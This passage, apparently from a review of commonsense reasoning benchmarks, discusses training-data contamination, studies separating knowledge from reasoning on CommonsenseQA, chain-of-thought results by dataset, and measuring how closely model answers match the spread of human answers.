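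These searches cover only a small part of a large model's training data, and they can miss paraphrases because they look for runs of matching words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* counts runs of 13 words, but the question "What do audiences clap for?" has only five. A developer can also train a model on a dataset's published training items, which teaches it the writers' habits without revealing any test items.

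Balepur and colleagues searched the web for benchmark items and compared models' accuracy on the items they found with their accuracy on the rest. The models did slightly worse on the items found online, scoring 74% against 78% on CommonsenseQA and 90% against 91% on PIQA. They correctly answered every SocialIQA item found online, but there were probably very few. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the models' scores on these three datasets.

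A closed-book test on an entity-based dataset depends on the model having read facts such as Aristotle's death in 322 BC. Leakage is a problem when the model has also read the test question with its label, "no". StrategyQA and CREAK were not among the nine benchmarks in the *FLUX* search.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning in CommonsenseQA

Two studies from 2025 used CommonsenseQA to find out whether models fail because they lack knowledge or because they reason badly. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, sorted its questions by how much knowledge a model used in reaching the answer. Their method, ReComSBench, has four steps:

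1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, writes several chains of reasoning for a question.
2. From the chains that reach the labeled answer, the method keeps the one that uses the fewest pieces of knowledge.
3. It removes anything already stated in the question.
4. The number of pieces left is the question's difficulty.

One question asks where all animals live, and the options include the moon, zoos and the surface of the earth. Answering correctly requires knowing that animals need air and water, and inferring that the moon can't support them.

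Without writing out its reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1% on the easiest third of the questions and 59.3% on the hardest third. When Lian and colleagues gave it the listed knowledge, the gap shrank from 24.8 points to 6.9, and its overall score rose from 73.2% to 83.8%. They interpret the original gap as a sign of hidden reasoning demands.

The gap shows that questions in the same dataset vary greatly in difficulty, but it does not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. The listed knowledge includes conclusions the model reached along the way, such as that the moon can't support animals, so supplying it also supplies some of the reasoning. The method also starts from the labeled answer, and a debatable label may take more statements to justify, which would put disputed questions in the hardest third.

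Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ACCORD*, took the opposite approach and made real-world knowledge unhelpful. They added absurd premises to CommonsenseQA questions and tested whether models followed them. One question asks for the first place someone ends up after leaving the planet, and the usual answer is "outer space". The added premises might include these:

- Suppose that "pay debts" is part of a forest.
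- Suppose that a forest appears near the planet.
- Suppose that outer space is part of a watch.
- Suppose that a watch does not appear near the planet.

Together, the premises point to "pay debts". The team could move the "not" to make equally strange premises point to "outer space" instead. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a model relies on the ordinary answer. The team also varied the number of steps from one to five and added irrelevant statements.

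GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B did much better when the premises supported the ordinary answer. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, while irrelevant statements made little difference. When the premises pointed to a different answer, all three models eventually scored below chance. Random guessing would score near chance, so they must have kept choosing the ordinary answer.

A correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that a model reasoned its way there. Roewer-Després and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ordinary commonsense tests mostly measure what a model can recite, because their own items resemble logic puzzles more than everyday situations. Ignoring the claim that outer space is part of a watch is often sensible. They did not test people, and they expect that crowd workers with limited time would also do badly. The results also come from 2024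 models given a simple prompt, and newer models that reason at length may follow such premises much better.

Both studies concern a concept-based dataset. CoLoTa is the closest equivalent for entities, but it uses less familiar facts rather than false ones.

### Does writing out the steps help?

Sprague and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting. Averaged over their 14 models, the published scores show these changes:

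| Dataset | Direct answer | With written steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.9% | −1.3 |
| SocialIQA | 68.2% | 66.9% | −1.3 |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 86.4% | +0.1 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 |

StrategyQA was the exception, with consistent gains for ten of the 14 models. Its questions require several facts, and writing each one down makes it available for the next step. Weaker models gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 55.8% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%, perhaps because it could already combine the facts without writing them out.

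This difference does not cleanly separate the two families, because the only entity-based dataset in the comparison is StrategyQA, whose writers deliberately made its questions multi-step. CREAK's claims often need only one fact and one inference, so written steps might help less there. The result also does not show that common sense never needs long reasoning. In *SCoRE*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a commonsense test with longer chains of reasoning because they considered existing tests too narrow and their reasoning too short.

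The evidence for newer models is indirect because many of them reason before answering by default, so there is often no direct answer to compare. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested, several of which can reason this way, averaged no higher on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. This comparison is rough because the ten include weak models. But extra reasoning can't do much about disputed labels, such as the one for Ash's feelings, because a model can't work out by reasoning that the label isn't "proud".

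### Measuring agreement instead of matching one label

Another response to disputed labels is to stop requiring a single right answer. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, asked 100 people each of 101 questions about details that a sentence leaves out, such as what someone uses to put cheese on a pizza. They grouped similar answers and compared the spread of people's answers with the spread of a model's, using a measure called KL divergence:

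D = Σ g × log(g / h)

For each group of answers, g is the share of people who gave it and h is the share of the model's answers in that group. D is 0 when g and h match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose 60% of people say someone boils water in a kettle, 30% say a pot and 10% say a cup. One model gives these answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and another gives "kettle" 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. A test with "kettle" as its only label would favor the second model. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.02 for the first model and 0.96 for the second, so the first model's distribution of answers is much closer to people's.

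In tests, people came much closer to the human spread of answers than the language models did. But collecting 100 answers at $0.15 each costs $15 per question, about 45 times as much as a CommonsenseQA question. The workers were all English speakers in the United States, so the results describe common sense there.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) measure how commonsensical each statement and each person is. They then evaluate a language model both as one more individual and as a simulator of a group of people. These are different abilities, because a model could agree with the majority on every statement and still be unable to predict where people disagree.

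Measuring agreement with most people suits concept-based questions better than entity-based ones. If most people believed that Aristotle died in 400 BC, a model that gave the correct date of 322 BC would lose points.
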